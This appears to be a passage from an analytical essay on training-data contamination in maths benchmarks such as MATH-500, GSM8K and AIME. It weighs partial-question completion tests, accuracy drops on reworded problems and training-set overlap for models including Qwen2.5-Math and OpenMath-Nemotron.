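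Some models did not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test text the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, also assigned the text a high probability but had hardly any gap. A developer can inflate a benchmark score without training on any of its questions, for instance by training on very similar problems or by releasing the model snapshot that scores best on the benchmark.

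GSM1k uses new questions rather than reworded ones, so it does not test rewording. If a model scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, part of its GSM8K score does not carry over to similar problems, but the model might still answer a paraphrased GSM8K question correctly.

### Completing MATH questions from partial text

A more direct test for leaked questions is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500 and several other datasets. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original question, which asks how many such *n* make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

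The table shows how often models reproduced the remaining text exactly after seeing the first 60% of a question.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

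This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. The Qwen2.5 models could not complete any questions from AIME 2025 or this version of LiveMathBench, both of which came out after the models did.

It is harder to tell how much the leak raised Qwen's scores, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on the full MATH-500 questions. In the worst case, it had memorised the answer to every question whose text it could complete, and it solved only 39% of the others. The real inflation is probably smaller.

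Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the truncated questions, and found 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly even when given the full question. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% on full questions and 15.0% on truncated ones, so it kept about a third of its score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 43%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 74%. Models can evidently guess some answers from part of the question, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept a much larger share of its score than the two instruction-tuned models did.

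Wu's team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were right. Random rewards noticeably raised its MATH-500 score but did not reliably improve its performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. The team attribute the difference to memorised answers, but much of the MATH-500 gain came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Before this training, it scored 50.6% with the standard chat format and 72.2% without it.

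### False alarms and missed leaks

A model can sometimes complete a question it has never seen, because the ending is predictable. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often seven open-weight models do this. Given 80% of the text, the models exactly completed 6.2% of AIME 2026 problems, although the competition took place after every model's release. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that is left to complete.

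When models were shown 60% of a question's text or less, exact matching produced no false alarms on AIME problems, so the 54.6% figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reliable. Looser matching, which accepts a close overlap in wording, is less reliable. With looser matching, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 questions with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left.

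Anand then counted only the questions that models from other families generally could not complete. This left 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5.8% for its 1.5-billion-parameter version, and at most 1.6% for each of the other five models.

The test also misses leaks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet when given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 question, it completed only 2.6% of them exactly. Qwen3-14B also completed far fewer than its base model. Later training can apparently suppress word-for-word recall, though the model may keep some of the benefit of having seen the questions.

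*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a different contamination score for MATH, which was 14.8% for the baseline, the older Pythia-1.4B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. The signal disappeared on a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper treats this as proof of memorisation, but Pythia-1.4B is a weak baseline because a more capable model may find maths text easier to predict even if it hasn't seen that text before. Neither this study nor Anand's includes an open-weight model released in 2026, so there is less evidence about the newest models.

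### Questions with missing information

Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models*, removed a necessary piece of information from questions based on MATH-500. One question defines two functions, *f* and *g*, and originally asked for *g*(*f*(5) − 1). The altered version leaves the input to *g* blank. A careful solver would point out that the input is missing, but many models filled it in and kept solving.

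| Model | Gaps filled |
|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 50% |
| Kimi (accessed through an API) | 18% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that small open-weight models depend heavily on memorised training data, but the results give this little support. The percentages fit a test of 34 questions, so only two questions separate the smallest Qwen model from GPT-4o. A model may also fill in a missing value by inventing a plausible one rather than remembering it. A better test would check how often the model restored the exact value from the original question, and compare that with its guesses on new questions.

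### Problems from MATH and from competition archives

*MathRobust-LV* takes half of its problems from MATH and half from the competition archives of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), so comparing the two halves is another way to check for contamination. If the drops came mainly from memorised benchmark questions, accuracy should fall more on the MATH half.

The 29 open-weight models lost an average of 1.5 points on the MATH problems and 3.6 on the AoPS problems. Without the four models that scored below 50% overall, the average losses were 2.6 and 4.0 points.

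This is weak evidence against contamination, because the AoPS problems are much harder. The 25 stronger models averaged 90% on the original MATH problems and 62% on the AoPS ones, so they probably had many more borderline answers on the AoPS half. Measured by odds, they lost more on MATH (23%) than on AoPS (15%). Kirtane and colleagues chose problems rated 4 or 5 in both halves, but MATH's ratings stop at 5, while the AoPS scale appears to go up to 10. The topics also differ, since about half of the MATH problems are algebra and more than half of the AoPS problems are counting and probability. The AoPS problems are public too, so models may have seen them in training.

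The results for individual models hint more strongly at contamination. The three largest losses on the MATH problems were for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (8.1 points), its 1.5-billion-parameter counterpart (8.0) and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B (5.3). All three were built on Qwen2.5-Math models, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced much of MATH-500. But a loss of 8 points is only about five of the 65 problems, and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, also built on a Qwen2.5-Math model, lost only 1.1 points.

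### Why did OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lose so much?

OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B had the largest overall loss in *MathRobust-LV*, 11.5 points, and most of it came from the AoPS problems.

| Model | MATH, original to reworded | AoPS, original to reworded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 86.1% to 80.8% | 64.6% to 46.9% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 92.3% to 91.2% | 73.9% to 73.1% |

Its training problems came from the same website. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting 540,000 problems from the AoPS community forums. Kirtane's team used the site's archive of past competitions, but forum members often discuss competition problems, so the two sets may well overlap.

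The model would have had many chances to memorize any problem that was in both the training data and the test. The training data contained an average of about six written solutions per problem, and the model went through the data six times, then through a harder subset four more times. Moshkov's team filtered out questions that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks, but *MathRobust-LV* did not exist yet. They also removed multiple-choice questions, which would have excluded at least some of the AoPS problems in the test. One of Kirtane's published examples, about a professor's lottery ticket, is multiple-choice.

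The main problem with this explanation is that the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, lost less than 1 point on the AoPS problems. Both models trained on the same problems, and a larger model should memorise at least as many. The smaller model would have had to memorise about a third of the AoPS problems to explain its loss on them. If the larger model had memorised the same third, it should have lost about 9 points.

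The limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer may partly explain this. An earlier 14-billion-parameter model from the same project averaged 11,203 tokens per solution on competition problems. If the 1.5B model writes at similar length, many of its answers would have been close to the limit.

The smaller model does not rely on memory alone. It averaged 49.5% on AIME 2025, which Moshkov's team reserved for validation, compared with 21.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Contamination may have caused its large loss in *MathRobust-LV*, but this remains a hypothesis. Anyone could easily check it by searching the public training set for the 65 AoPS problems. The answer also matters for newer models, because *Nemotron-Math* (2025) reuses problems from the same collection in another open training set.

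### Drops on questions that models have not seen

Contamination can't fully explain the drops on altered questions, because models also lose accuracy on questions that did not exist when they were trained. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tests models on competition problems recast in a context. On one of the paper's two types of altered question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 38% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 33% on AIME 2025. The instruction-tuned version lost 44% and 45%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions from partial text but none of the AIME 2025 questions, so if memorisation explained the losses, its 2024 loss should have been much larger than its 2025 loss.

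The comparison is rough. Each competition has 30 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 10.8% and 5.0% on the originals, so the losses amount to about one problem or less. Putting an abstract problem in context may also make it harder, not just reword it.

Some models remain stable despite heavy training on mathematics, which is another objection to the contamination explanation. The objection is weaker for models that already solve nearly everything, such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, because memorised answers could hardly have raised their scores. It is stronger for OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, which failed about a quarter of the AoPS problems, leaving plenty of room for memorised answers to raise its original score.

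### When the training data is undisclosed

If a developer does not publish a model's training data, its score on an old benchmark is best treated as an upper estimate of its ability on similar questions. The possible error is smaller for high scores. If a model scoring 95% had memorised the answers to a random half of the test, it could still solve 90% of the questions without memorisation. For a model scoring 75%, the figure would be 50%.

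Anyone who has the weights can run the partial-text test. If the model is given 60% or less of each question's text, with at least 15 words missing, and completes many questions exactly, those questions were very probably in its training data. If it completes none, the questions may still have been in the training data, as the DeepSeek distilled models suggest.

A drop in accuracy on reworded questions is not enough to show contamination, because a model that has never seen the benchmark can also be sensitive to wording. To separate the two causes, researchers could reword both the old questions and a set of equally difficult questions written after the model's release. The drop on the new questions would measure sensitivity to wording, and any additional drop on the old ones would be evidence of contamination.
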